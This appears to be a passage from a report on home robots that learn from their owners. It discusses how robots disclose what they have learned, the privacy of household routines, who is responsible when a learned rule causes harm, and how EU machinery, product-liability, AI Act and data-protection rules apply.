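Each of the four items made people feel better informed. Only the robot's own estimate of its success significantly improved their predictions, and even with it they were right only 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so someone who predicted success every time would have been right slightly more often. The scoring may be part of the reason, because the researchers didn't ask for a yes or no and counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure.

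The estimates were also more accurate than a real robot's would be. The researchers presented the real success rates as the robot's estimates so that they wouldn't have to build a program to produce them. Even so, when people were most confident that the robot would succeed, the average estimate on their screens was only about 76%. Sheidlower and colleagues see this as a possible sign of poor calibration, since a robot with that success rate fails about one time in four.

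In written comments, 31 people preferred real past results, 30 preferred the robot's estimates, and many used both. Some distrusted the estimates, while others said that past results helped only if the earlier task was similar enough. Large majorities found each of the four items useful, including the descriptions of failures, even though these did not make people more comfortable with the robot. Such descriptions can help people prepare. For example, someone who knows that the robot tends to drop things can stand near the vase. In a follow-up study, 14 people who watched a real robot arm put soup cans on a shelf also found all four items useful. One worried about a can falling on a tiled floor.

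These figures measure how reliably a robot performs a task, not whether it has learned the right one. If Ada's robot brings the tray to whoever is on the sofa and never spills anything, its success rate could be 100%, even counting the evenings when her grandson gets the tablets. Seeing only the success rate could make her trust a wrong lesson more, so the robot has to show what it counts as success next to the number.

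### Distraction from teaching

Understanding a robot and training it compete for the same attention. *A Human-Centered Perspective on Interactive Robot Learning*, a research poster by Beierling and Vollmer, raises this as a possible problem with augmented reality (AR). In their latest experiment, 48 people each took part in one of three versions of a robot's training: watching it learn by itself, giving it several kinds of feedback, or giving the same kinds of feedback while AR images showed the hidden parts of its learning.

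| | Watched only | Gave feedback | Gave feedback with AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in understanding | | | Largest |
| Attempts before the first hit (median) | 39.5 | 24 | 14.5 |
| Successful hits (median) | 2 | 13 | 9 |

People with AR understood the robot best and got their first hit soonest, but their robots ended up with fewer hits than the robots of people who gave feedback without AR. Perhaps they spent the later attempts looking at the images. The poster reports no statistical test of these differences, so they could also be due to chance. In the potting-soil and table-setting experiment described earlier, AR previews combined with written feedback led to much better robots, so AR does not always make results worse. One difference is that those participants looked at previews between demonstrations and could take their time.

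People's preferences are a poor guide to what works. In an earlier experiment by the same group, 33 people taught a robot to play mini-golf. Those who could use several kinds of feedback liked guiding the robot best, but guidance showed no measurable connection with success. Reducing how much the robot explored was linked to success, but people underrated it. A manufacturer that kept the displays owners liked best might therefore keep ones that work less well.

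Distraction can also be dangerous. Walker considers both badly timed alerts and too much status information hazards, and argues that a poor attempt at transparency can be worse than none. Extra information does not always overwhelm people. Automatic warnings about clashing rules did not change the teaching system's usability score, although those participants were sitting at a laptop with nothing else to do.

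### A list of routines is a record of the household

To bring someone's tablets at the right time, a robot has to know when she takes them. In *Privacy and Personalization*, Schrum and Gombolay (2023) point out that robots often need intimate information about a person, including details of her health or personality, to adapt to her. A list of the plans a robot has learned puts this information in plain language in one place.

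Ada lives alone, so she can read her own list without learning anything about anyone else. In a hypothetical second household, Ruth, who is 84, lives with her son Paul. Paul keeps the robot and corrects it, so he is its owner, and Ruth is the person it cares for. Ruth's daughter lives in another city and would like to see the app.

| What the robot has learned | What it reveals | Who has a reason to know |
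|---|---|---|
| Bring the tablets at eight | Ruth takes medicine, and when | Ruth, Paul and anyone who stands in for him |
| Stay out of the bathroom from seven to half past | When Ruth washes | Anyone in the house who gives the robot orders |
| Light the hall when someone gets up at three | Ruth sleeps badly | Ruth and Paul, and her doctor if she agrees |
| Clean the living room on Thursday afternoons | The house is empty then | Ruth and Paul |

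Paul lives there, so none of this is secret from him. The daughter may have good reasons to worry about her mother, but the list would let her keep track of what Ruth does at night from 200 miles away. Ruth might not mind, or she might mind very much but find it hard to say so because her daughter helps pay for the robot. In a less friendly family, one person could use the list to control another.

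Little research directly addresses the drawbacks of showing owners more of what a robot has learned. For *Who Owns the Robot?* (2025), Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues held workshops with 22 people about robots that coach users in mental wellbeing. The participants were visitors to a science festival, women in computer science, and researchers in the history and philosophy of science. They asked who could read the data, whether it was confidential and where it was stored. One group said they would not use such a robot if their employer had access to the data, and suggested they might feel differently if a healthcare provider owned the robot.

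The workshop participants' worry about having to "perform a type of wellness" could also apply at home, although the workshops did not ask about relatives and a daughter is not an employer. If Ruth knows that her daughter checks when she gets up at night, she may lie awake instead of going to the kitchen for water.

People also change their minds about what they want to share. Dietrich's *Towards Privacy-preserving Personalized Social Robots By Enabling Dynamic Boundary Management* draws on the psychologist Irwin Altman, who described privacy as a boundary that people keep adjusting to the situation and the people around them. Dietrich's example is an office robot that recognises faces and can tell one colleague where it last saw another. It can also record passers-by, who may not realise it. A single privacy setting chosen on the first day fits such cases badly, because people are poor at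 predicting what they will want in new situations.

Apart from whatever data protection law requires, the fairest starting point is that Ruth can see every lesson about her on the robot's list and decide who else sees it. Paul needs an exception, because he can't correct a dangerous rule that he isn't allowed to read. He needs to see only the rule, such as "light the hall at three", not the dates of the 40 nights from which the robot learned it. Ruth's daughter would see nothing unless Ruth agreed, and might then get only an alert when her mother hadn't taken her tablets.

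This conflicts with the case for a detailed change log, because people often need the events behind a lesson to see that it is wrong, and those events are the most private part of the record. The robot could show them only to the person they concern. That would work for Ruth as long as she can understand them. If she develops dementia, someone else has to decide for her, and that may well be the relative who wants to read the list.

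A robot can also reveal private information when it speaks. If it says "I am bringing your heart tablets" in front of guests, they learn about Ruth's illness, whatever the settings in the app. Hiding the list does not delete the information either, and the robot still acts on it.

Explaining why a robot is asking for information may also make people less willing to give it. Schrum and Gombolay planned an experiment in which a robot would ask for information about people's skill, personality or health, with or without an explanation. They expected explanations to increase comfort in most circumstances. They also thought an explanation could sometimes lower people's willingness to share, by drawing attention to the request or giving a reason that people didn't accept. The paper reports no results. If explanations do reduce sharing, the manufacturer loses some data, but someone who refuses because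 she now understands the request is no worse off for the explanation.

### Layers, flags and selective warnings

The usual answer to overload is to disclose in layers. The robot gives a short statement first, and the owner can open further levels for the conditions, the evidence and the history. Kulesza and colleagues suggested something similar in 2013 without testing it. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, tested layers in explanations of a program's training data. People preferred detailed explanations even though these took more mental effort. Revealing the detail step by step did not effectively reduce the effort, but it made people feel they had learned more.

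A summary of the work on Anik's website, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, presents layered explanations more favourably. It reports that people who got the detail in steps found it about as demanding as others found a short summary. The paper's abstract is safer to rely on.

| Response | Cost it is meant to reduce | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of detail | Attention | Software only: little relief of mental effort, but a stronger feeling of having learned |
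| One short lesson on how the system learns | Attention, false confidence | Software only: better understanding five days later |
| A message that a case is unusual | False confidence | Software only: seeing the formula no longer made people worse at correcting mistakes |
| The robot's estimate of its own success | False confidence | Videos of real robots: better predictions, with estimates taken from real results |
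| Warnings only for lessons that could hurt someone | Attention, distraction | No direct test with home robots |
| A button that stops the robot collecting personal data for a while, and a sign when it is tracking someone | Exposure | Proposed by Dietrich, not tested |
| Different access for each member of the household | Exposure | No direct test with home robots |

The case for selective warnings therefore rests on reasoning. Suppose a robot learns 20 things in a month, one of them dangerous. If it announces all 20 and Ada reads a quarter of its messages, she has a 25% chance of reading the dangerous one. If it announces only the lessons it classes as dangerous, she might read 90% of those. Her chance of seeing the warning is 0.9 × f, where f is the probability that the robot classes the dangerous lesson correctly. Selective warnings do better whenever f is above 0.25/0.9, or about 28%.

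With these invented figures, even a mediocre filter works better than announcing everything. But when the filter wrongly leaves out a lesson, Ada gets no message about it. The fixed categories suggested earlier would cover the tray, because it carries medicine, but not a robot learning to leave the laundry basket at the top of the stairs because its owner always picks it up there. The owner knows the basket is there, but a guest going to the bathroom at night doesn't. This lesson would appear only in the full list, so the robot still has to keep one.

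## Whether disclosure moves responsibility to the owner

If a guest trips over that laundry basket, the manufacturer can point out that the lesson was in the owner's list. The owner can reply that she never opened the list and never meant to teach the robot anything. Their dispute is partly about blame and partly about money, which are separate questions because a person may have to pay for an accident that wasn't their fault.

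### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can do harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. On his account, a person is responsible for something only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual gives the operator this control by specifying what the machine will do. If she then uses the machine as specified, she accepts responsibility for the results. For a candle, common knowledge serves as the manual, so a man who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

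A machine that keeps learning may do things that no manual describes. Matthias imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog that learns that galloping saves battery power, then runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop and could not predict it, and the parents only put the robot to use. Better engineering would not remove the problem entirely, because a robot that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

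Disclosure could narrow this gap. A notice telling Ada where the tray will go is like a new page of the manual, added after the sale. If it is accurate and she can act on it, then by Matthias's reasoning she gains some of the control the manufacturer has lost. He also allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a machine without properly advertising its dangers, even if it is not responsible for the particular accident.

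Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, agree that nobody can fully predict a learning robot, but they deny that this leaves a gap. Their case for the limits of prediction draws on a branch of learning theory whose guarantees have the form

P(error ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

The error here is the share of situations in which the learned rule gives the wrong answer, and ε and δ are small numbers. Such a guarantee limits how often the robot errs but not how badly. With an ε of 1%, Ada's tray could go to the wrong place on three or four evenings a year, and those could be the evenings when her grandson visits.

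Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008), in *Learning robots interacting with humans*, trace these limits to background hypotheses that every learning robot needs and nobody can be sure of. One such hypothesis for Ada's robot is that two weeks with her on the sofa are a fair sample of all her evenings. Santoro and colleagues analyse responsibility for damage in light of these limits, and outline research to help people anticipate and cope with robots' harmful errors.

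The 2006 paper argues against Matthias that control is necessary for moral blame but not for every kind of responsibility. Parents sometimes have to pay for damage their children cause, and pet owners for damage by their animals, even when nobody can trace a clear chain of causes back to them. Producers pay on the principle that whoever takes the profits also bears the losses. Matthias deliberately treated moral and legal responsibility together, but the reply seems right here, because a society can decide who compensates an injured child without first finding someone to blame.

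Marino and Tamburrini's reply shows that someone can fill the responsibility gap, but not who, because their examples support different answers. Ada should pay if a learning robot is like a dog, but the manufacturer should pay if liability depends on who profits.

Gunkel, a philosopher at Northern Illinois University, distinguishes three later responses. "Instrumentalism 2.0" treats robots as tools, so people are always responsible for what robots do. Machine ethics looks for some responsibility in the machine itself, and hybrid responsibility spreads it over people and machines together. Giving Ada's robot a share would achieve little, since it has no money and any show of remorse from it would comfort nobody. The hybrid view describes her case better, because an engineer chose the pressure pad, a manager approved a tray without a lock, and Ada sat on the sofa. The encyclopedia entry *Computing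 and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility is harder to assign when people and technical components share the work and affect one another.

### The transfer argument

A manufacturer that wants to rely on disclosure could argue as follows:

1. The robot or its app showed the owner the lesson before it caused harm.
2. She understood what the robot would do in the situation that led to the harm.
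3. She could have changed the lesson or stopped the robot from acting on it.
4. Anyone who knowingly leaves a danger in place when she could remove it answers for the harm.
5. Therefore, the owner answers for the harm.

Suppose Ada's robot has learned to bring the tray to whoever sits on the sofa, and one evening her grandson swallows some of the tablets. The events beforehand could differ in three ways.

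In one version, the robot had asked, "May I give the tablets to anyone on the sofa, even a child? I can't tell people apart." Ada thought of her grandson and tapped "allow" because she expected to be in the room. In another, the app had added "evening routine improved" to a list of 60 items, three menus down. Ada never opened that item to see the full rule. In the last version, Ada has dementia. She got the clear warning and tapped "allow", but had forgotten it by the time her grandson came.

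| | Clear warning ignored | Warning buried in the app | Clear warning, owner with dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the robot or app show her the lesson? | Yes | Only in a formal sense | Yes |
| Did she understand it? | Yes | No | Perhaps when she read it, but not when it mattered |
| Could she have changed it? | Yes, if she had a reasonable alternative | Yes, had she known about it | Probably only with help |
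| Does she answer for the harm? | Yes, at least in part | No | No |

The argument is strongest when Ada ignores a clear warning, but even then it depends on her alternatives. If she could only cancel the delivery, she had to weigh a risk to her grandson against missing her own tablets. A third button, "only after I enter my code", would have given her a real choice, and not pressing it would be much harder to excuse.

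Even a sound version of the argument shows only that Ada deserves blame, not that the manufacturer deserves none. Ada's blame doesn't reduce the manufacturer's, because blame isn't a fixed quantity. The manufacturer knew enough about the danger to write the warning, and it could have put a lock on the tray. In *Robots Liability*, Zornoza, Moreno and colleagues treat a lack of limits on what a robot can learn as a design deficiency, for which the programmer is liable. Compensation, however, is a fixed sum, so whatever Ada pays reduces what the manufacturer has to pay.

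The argument fails for the buried warning because Ada didn't understand the lesson. Zornoza and colleagues hold that users take on only the risks they may know about, and that product information must be clear and detailed. Although Ada could have read the rule, the manufacturer can't fairly blame her for missing it, because it chose to put the rule three menus down under a cheerful label, where it could expect most owners never to look.

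The version in which Ada has dementia is harder, because she may have understood the warning at ten in the morning but needed to remember it at eight in the evening. Decker, Dillmann and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Service robotics* that some people who use robots at home have reduced cognitive abilities, which can make the manual hard to read, and that older users may overestimate what a robot can do. A company that sells a medicine robot to older people can foresee this and shouldn't treat one tap on a screen as lasting consent.

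Ignoring everything Ada decides after a diagnosis would also be wrong, because many people with early dementia can still judge who should come into their bedroom. For lessons that could hurt someone, the robot could ask her again before acting on them, or ask a second person whom she has chosen. The transfer argument can apply to her son if he has agreed to review these lessons and he saw the lesson in question, understood it and could change it, rather than merely having the password to the app.

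### The nearest person to blame

In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Ada could easily end up in this position. The record would show that she tapped "allow" at 10:14, but it might not show that an engineer had decided years earlier to detect people with a pressure pad. She didn't choose the sensor, the learning method or the wording of the question. A change log could make this worse by listing her as the robot's teacher, since it can be hard to trace a behaviour to one person from such a log when several people have trained the robot.

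Elish's idea is about where blame tends to fall. It doesn't refute the transfer argument, but it is a reason to suspect that people will accept the argument's conclusion without checking its premises. The danger is greatest with last-moment announcements, which give Ada only a few seconds to hear the robot, think of the child and shout. A notice three days earlier, with a working undo button, gives her much more control, so blaming her for ignoring it is fairer.

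### What the manufacturer gains by telling or hiding

If disclosure moves liability to the owner, a manufacturer has a reason to disclose to protect itself. It would then want a record of the owner's consent to everything the robot learns, even which cupboard holds the cups, and its lawyers would choose the wording. Owners would get more notices and probably read a smaller share of them.

But the same records can prove that the product was defective. A log might show that the robot never had a way to recognise Ada, or that the company had heard about the same mistake from other homes. Without a log, an injured family may be unable to show what went wrong. Busch, Kirchhoff and colleagues, in *Stores are Liable for Their Robots!?*, note that reconstructing the chain of events is often impossible, or costs too much compared with the damage.

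A simple model shows how these incentives compete. Let D be the damages, q₀ the chance that the family can prove a defect without the robot's records, and q₁ the chance with them. If disclosure also moves a share s of the damages to the owner, the manufacturer saves money by disclosing when

q₁ · (1 − s) · D < q₀ · D.

Suppose the damages are €100,000 and the records raise the chance of proof from 30% to 60%. Without disclosure, the manufacturer expects to pay €30,000. If disclosure moves 60% of the damages to the owner, it expects to pay 0.6 × 0.4 × €100,000 = €24,000, so it discloses. If only 20% moves, it expects to pay €48,000 and would rather keep no records. These figures are invented, and the model leaves out reputation and the accidents that good disclosure prevents.

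Changing only one incentive could backfire. If warnings never reduced what a manufacturer had to pay, it would have less reason to overload owners with warnings but more reason to withhold them. A duty to keep records, and a rule that resolves doubt against the manufacturer when they are missing, would remove the benefit of hiding information. Decker and colleagues also point out that overly strict liability standards can keep robots off the market, while overly lax ones can make people distrust robots if they turn out to have many defects.

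The fairest arrangement in the tray case is probably for the manufacturer to compensate the child first and then recover part of the money from the owner if she knowingly accepted the danger. The manufacturer can spread the cost over every robot it sells, and it would have to prove that the owner understood the warning, so the family wouldn't have to prove that she didn't.

### Dividing liability by training

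In February 2017, the European Parliament adopted recommendations to the European Commission on civil law rules for robots, which were proposals rather than law. As Zornoza and colleagues describe them, a person's share of liability would depend on the robot's capacity to learn and on what it had learned from its owner. The longer the robot had been taught, the more responsible its teacher would be. Parliament also warned against confusing skills that someone had taught the robot with skills it had learned entirely on its own.

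This would base Ada's liability on what she taught the robot, while the transfer argument bases it on what she knew. Length of training is a poor measure of either. If Ada spent another year on the sofa, the robot would get no new evidence about who the tray is for, yet her share of the liability would increase. An owner who spent months patiently correcting her robot could also owe more than one who let it pick up bad habits. The distinction between teaching and self-learning is sensible, but Ada's case falls between the two because the robot learned from her behaviour without her knowing she was teaching it.

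Zornoza and colleagues think that learning is too narrow a basis for liability, since owners can also cause hardware and software failures. They propose a "Robotic Liability Matrix", which divides an accident into stages and scores each one with yes/no questions. Their example is Fitorobot, a 756 kg machine from the University of Almería that sprays plants in greenhouses. In their simplest case, the user starts it without running the fault test or checking the corridor, where there is a box that the camera can't distinguish from the ground because they are the same colour. The robot hits the box and crushes some crops. The warning system works, and the user presses the emergency stop after some seconds.

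The published score is 5 points for the user and 1 for the producer. Under the scoring rule, these answers produce it:

| Question | Answer | Who gets the point |
|---|---|---|
| Did the sensor fail? | No | User |
| Did the user run the fault test? | No | User |
| Did the warning system work? | Yes | User |
| Did the user's conduct have anything to do with the obstacle? | Yes | User |
| Was there fault or negligence? | Yes | User |
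| Was there an extenuating circumstance? | No | Nobody |
| Was there an aggravating circumstance? | No | Producer |

The user's share is therefore 5/6, or about 83%. But the chapter's commentary says the camera was faulty and that the producer gets a point for this. If the answer to the question about the sensor is "yes", the same rule gives the user 4 points and the producer 2, and the user's share falls to 67%. A method meant to replace rough judgement shouldn't depend this much on one ambiguous answer.

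The user also gets a point because the warning worked, even though he responded by stopping the robot. Under this scoring, a warning that works moves responsibility to whoever receives it, regardless of what they do next.

In a second case, the touch sensor and the warning system also fail. Each failure adds 3 points to each side, bringing the user to 11 points (61%) and the producer to 7 (39%). The user's failure to run the fault test counts against him three times, once for each component.

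Both cases concern a closed version of the robot that the user can't customise, so they don't show how the matrix would apply to a learned plan. Zornoza and colleagues list learning capability as a factor and say they are still developing the method. If they added questions about disclosure, Ada might get two of three points towards responsibility in the case of the buried warning, because the app showed her the lesson and she could have changed it. But she didn't understand the lesson, and the transfer argument needs all of its premises, so it gives no reason to hold her responsible at all.

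### Whom people expect to pay

In a study presented at the robotics conference RO-MAN in 2023, Busch and colleagues tested what non-experts expect. The participants, mostly from the Technical University of Darmstadt, played customers in a mock DIY store, where a two-armed robot controlled by a hidden operator advised them and handed over a bottle of mould remover. The handover succeeded for 22 people, while for another 22 the robot let go at a moment chosen to make the bottle fall without making it obvious who was at fault. Bells inside the bottle made the fall loud.

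Everyone then rated how much they agreed that the store, the customer and the robot should each be liable for damage, from 1 ("totally disagree") to 5 ("totally agree"). The ratings, estimated with a statistical model that included age, were 4.8 for the store, 2.5 for the customer and 2.3 for the robot. They did not differ significantly between people who had seen the bottle fall and people who hadn't.

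Participants also compared the parties in pairs. On a scale from 1 (the store is responsible) to 7 (the robot is responsible), the estimated rating was significantly higher after a failed handover (3.4) than after a successful one (2.4). Blame did not shift significantly from the store to the customer, but groups of 22 may be too small to detect a moderate shift. The failed handover also lowered participants' mood, which Busch and colleagues think may have affected their judgement.

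Before letting go, the robot said it would hand over the bottle and open its hand. The researchers included this announcement partly to shift blame towards the customer, so it is a small example of the disclosure that Elish's idea gives reason to worry about. Participants still thought the store should pay. But every failed handover included the announcement, so the study can't show whether it shifted any blame.

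The participants were playing customers, which gave them a reason to excuse customers. The questionnaire also had no separate entry for the manufacturer. "Robot" could mean the company that built the machine, its software supplier, the seller or the machine itself, and some participants who chose it may have meant the manufacturer.

It is not obvious who in a home corresponds to the store. The store chose the robot and put it around other people, as Ada did when her grandson visited, so his parents might expect her to pay. But the store also profits from the robot, which makes it more like the manufacturer, while Ada is the person the robot serves. A study of home robots would have to list the manufacturer separately, use an accident caused by something the robot had learned, and show the owner a warning in only half of the cases.

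## What European law requires of robots that keep learning

European law has begun to regulate machines that learn, and most of the rules start to apply between December 2026 and August 2028. The rules require manufacturers to prevent robots from learning dangerous behaviour and, in some cases, to make the robot announce what it is about to do. None of the rules discussed here gives Ada a general right to see what her robot has learned.

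### Machine or household appliance

The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 (Article 54). It sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU, and its aims include protecting consumers (Article 1). A robot with motors and an arm fits the definition of machinery in Article 3(1).

However, Article 2(2)(p) excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. Recital 18, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, lists washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. A robot vacuum with Wi-Fi is very likely excluded too. A humanoid such as NEO is harder to classify, because it does housework but has some of the hazards of an industrial arm. The Regulation's definitions do not include "household appliance", so a manufacturer could argue that its humanoid is one.

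An excluded robot would still have to meet other safety rules, including the General Product Safety Regulation, under which a product's learning functions are relevant to whether it is safe. The rest of this section assumes that Ada's robot counts as machinery, unless otherwise stated.

### Rules for self-evolving machines

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains special requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy.

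| Part of Annex III | What the manufacturer must ensure | What this could mean for the tray |
|---|---|---|
| Part B, point 1 | The risk assessment covers hazards from the robot's intended evolution that are foreseeable at the time of sale | The company has to consider that a robot that learns medicine routines may learn the wrong recipient |
| Section 1.1.6(g) | Where relevant, the robot communicates its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand | The robot announces that it is going to the sofa |
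| Section 1.2.1 | The robot does not act beyond its defined task and movement space | It depends on how the company defined the task |
| Section 1.2.1 | Software that performs a safety function records data on its safety decisions, and the data is kept for a year | The evening routine may leave no record, because it isn't a safety function |
| Section 1.2.1 | It is always possible to correct the robot to keep it safe | Someone must be able to stop it from using a dangerous sofa rule |
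| Section 1.2.1 | Neither the robot nor its operators can change settings or rules in ways that could lead to hazardous situations, even while it is learning | The robot must not adopt a rule that would give tablets to a child |

The communication requirement gives "what it is going to do and why" as an example. The term "operator" includes anyone who operates or adjusts the machine, so Ada counts as one but her grandson does not. "I am taking the tray to the sofa because it is eight o'clock" would probably satisfy the requirement, although that explanation fits all three lessons. An authority could read "why" more strictly and expect the robot to add that it would bring the tray to anyone sitting there. Even then, the robot would explain only one planned trip, and Ada would have no list of its other lessons.

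The limit to a "defined task" is also open to interpretation. The delivery to the grandson falls within the task if the company defines it as carrying things around the home, but violates the limit if the task is to bring medicine to the person who takes it. A company might therefore prefer the broad definition, but it would then have to assess the risks of everything that definition allows.

The ban on dangerous rule changes protects the grandson best. The manufacturer would have a weak case for arguing that the danger comes from the medicine, not the machine, since the Annex defines a hazard as any potential source of injury or damage to health, and the robot brings the tablets to the child. Section 1.1.2(b) also requires the manufacturer to first design hazards out or minimise them, then add protective measures against those that remain, and finally inform users of the risks left over,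 so a locked tray comes before a warning in the app.

The safety records won't help Ada much either. The manufacturer has to enable them, but only to show a national authority that the robot complies if the authority makes a reasoned request. The same is true of a separate five-year log of interventions and safety software versions. The instructions for use are meant for her, but Article 3(17) defines them as information the manufacturer provides when the machine goes on sale or into service, so they can't describe a habit the robot picks up in her living room six months later.

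### Does a model fixed at sale evolve?

Article 3 does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Cristal Standards (2025), an industry blog, reports considerable debate about the term among AI practitioners and lawyers, and argues that it covers more than many technologists assume. The dispute is over whether it covers a network that the company trained before the sale and then froze, such as one that detects people through a camera.

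The EU Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to be involved in assessing systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions, if their behaviour is fully or partially self-evolving (Article 25(2) and Annex I, Part A, points 5 and 6). Manufacturers can assess most other machines themselves.

On the narrow reading, which better fits the ordinary meaning of "evolving", a frozen network doesn't evolve and so doesn't need the independent check. Recital 55 exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving", and Annex III refers to a "learning phase" and to hazards that arise during a machine's life. On the broad reading, a trained network needs the check because it differs from the software that recital 55 exempts, which engineers have programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. The reasons for the rule favor this reading, since recital 54 justifies the check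 by the systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data, and a frozen network can have all four. Until a court decides, a cautious manufacturer would pay for the independent check.

Ada's robot is an easier case because its behaviour changes after sale. This should be true even if its network is frozen and only its written notes change, since the Regulation refers to behaviour as well as logic. But the independent check covers only systems that perform safety functions, such as stopping the arm near a person. The sofa rule could therefore not need that check but still be subject to the other requirements in Annex III.

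### When the owner changes the robot

Someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine normally takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. Under Article 3(16), a change is substantial only if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on sale or into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
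4. It requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

What the robot learned during Ada's two weeks on the sofa does not meet the second condition, because the company designed it to learn from her. Unofficial software that made the arm move much faster might meet all four conditions. Even then, Ada would be covered by Article 18's exemption for non-professional users who modify their own machines for their own use. A care agency that altered its clients' robots in this way would not be exempt.

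Article 18 concerns a manufacturer's duties, such as repeating the safety assessment. It does not determine whether Ada has to compensate someone the robot injures.

### Who pays under the new liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers compensate people for harm from defective products, even without proof of negligence. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, so a robot that reached Ada in November 2026 would fall under the old rules. Because this is a directive, each member state has to write it into national law.

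A product is defective under Article 7(1) if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a breach of the Machinery Regulation can help to prove a defect. Article 7(2)(c) requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. The 2022 proposal, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), mentioned only learning. The recitals to the final text add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A company would therefore struggle to defend itself by arguing that nobody had programmed the sofa rule.

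Manufacturers could previously escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. Article 11(2) removes this defence for software within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), control includes the ability to supply updates, so it can last for years after the sale. Even so, the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market or into service, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear (Article 17).

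A warning does not by itself relieve the manufacturer of liability. Courts consider instructions and labelling as part of the product's presentation, but under the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Article 7(2)(h) makes the needs of the intended users relevant, so a manufacturer has a weaker case if it relies on a single tap by an owner with dementia. Under Article 15, the manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

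Whether an owner's mistake can reduce compensation depends on who is hurt. If Ada misses her tablets because she ignored a clear warning, a court may reduce her compensation (Article 13(2)). If her grandson swallows them, Ada is a third party, and Article 13(1) does not allow her mistake to reduce what the manufacturer owes him. National law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from her. This is close to the arrangement suggested earlier, in which the company pays the child first.

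If the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, a court can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has (Article 9). If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this (Article 10). This reduces the incentive to hide records, because hiding them doesn't help the manufacturer if the presumption makes a defect as easy to prove as the records would.

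Disclosure helps less if the robot never recorded what it learned, because the company then has nothing to disclose. Article 10(4) may still help, since a court can presume a defect when one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. But Ada's family would get clearer evidence under the Directive if another law required the robot to keep a change log.

### Which home robots count as high-risk AI

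The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), AI is high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an independent assessment. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* stopped most of the Act from applying directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

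| Home robot | High-risk? | Which rules apply, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum that only learns a floor plan | Usually not | No high-risk duties |
| Robot under the Machinery Regulation with a self-evolving system that stops it near people | Yes | New requirements in the Machinery Regulation, by 2 August 2028 |
| Companion robot that infers emotions from faces or voices | Yes | The AI Act directly, from 2 December 2027 |
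| Robot sold as a medical device that needs an independent assessment because of its AI | Yes | The AI Act directly, from 2 August 2028 |

The dispute over frozen networks therefore also affects how the AI Act applies. If a frozen safety system isn't self-evolving, it may not need an independent assessment and may not be high-risk.

Ada's evening routine is hard to classify. Under the new Article 6(1a), AI used solely for user assistance or convenience, without any safety role, is not a safety component. But Article 6(1b) still covers any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health. Learning the wrong rule is a failure, so it would be a poor reason to exempt the robot that it was following a rule it had learned when it served the grandson.

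Several duties in the AI Act would suit a learning robot. Article 13 requires information that lets people interpret a high-risk system's output and use it properly. Article 15(4) requires measures against feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn. Ada could easily get caught in such a loop. The robot brings her tablets to the sofa, so she makes sure to sit there at eight, and the robot treats this as more evidence that it should bring them there.

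However, Article 13 of the Act requires that information be given to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Ada is therefore not a deployer in her own home. When the Commission adapts these duties for machinery, it could require that owners also be informed, including about what the robot has learned since the sale. The amendment requires the Commission to reflect the relevant AI Act requirements, but it does not specify this change.

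A simpler duty applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers of AI that interacts directly with people to make sure those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious. This duty does not require the provider to tell Ada anything about the tray.

### Data protection and ISO 13482

Data protection law applies more directly to what the robot has learned. *Robots and Transparency* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019) describes transparency under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a proactive duty for technology that processes personal data. A company that decides why and how a robot processes such data must explain the processing to people in clear language (Articles 12 and 13). People can ask for a copy of their data (Article 15), have mistakes corrected (Article 16) and, in some circumstances, have it erased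 (Article 17). Data about when someone takes medicine can reveal information about their health, which has extra protection under Article 9.

These rights belong to the person the data concerns. In the second household, Ruth could ask for the record of her nights, but owning the robot would not entitle Paul to it. Ada's grandson has rights too, and his parents could exercise them for him.

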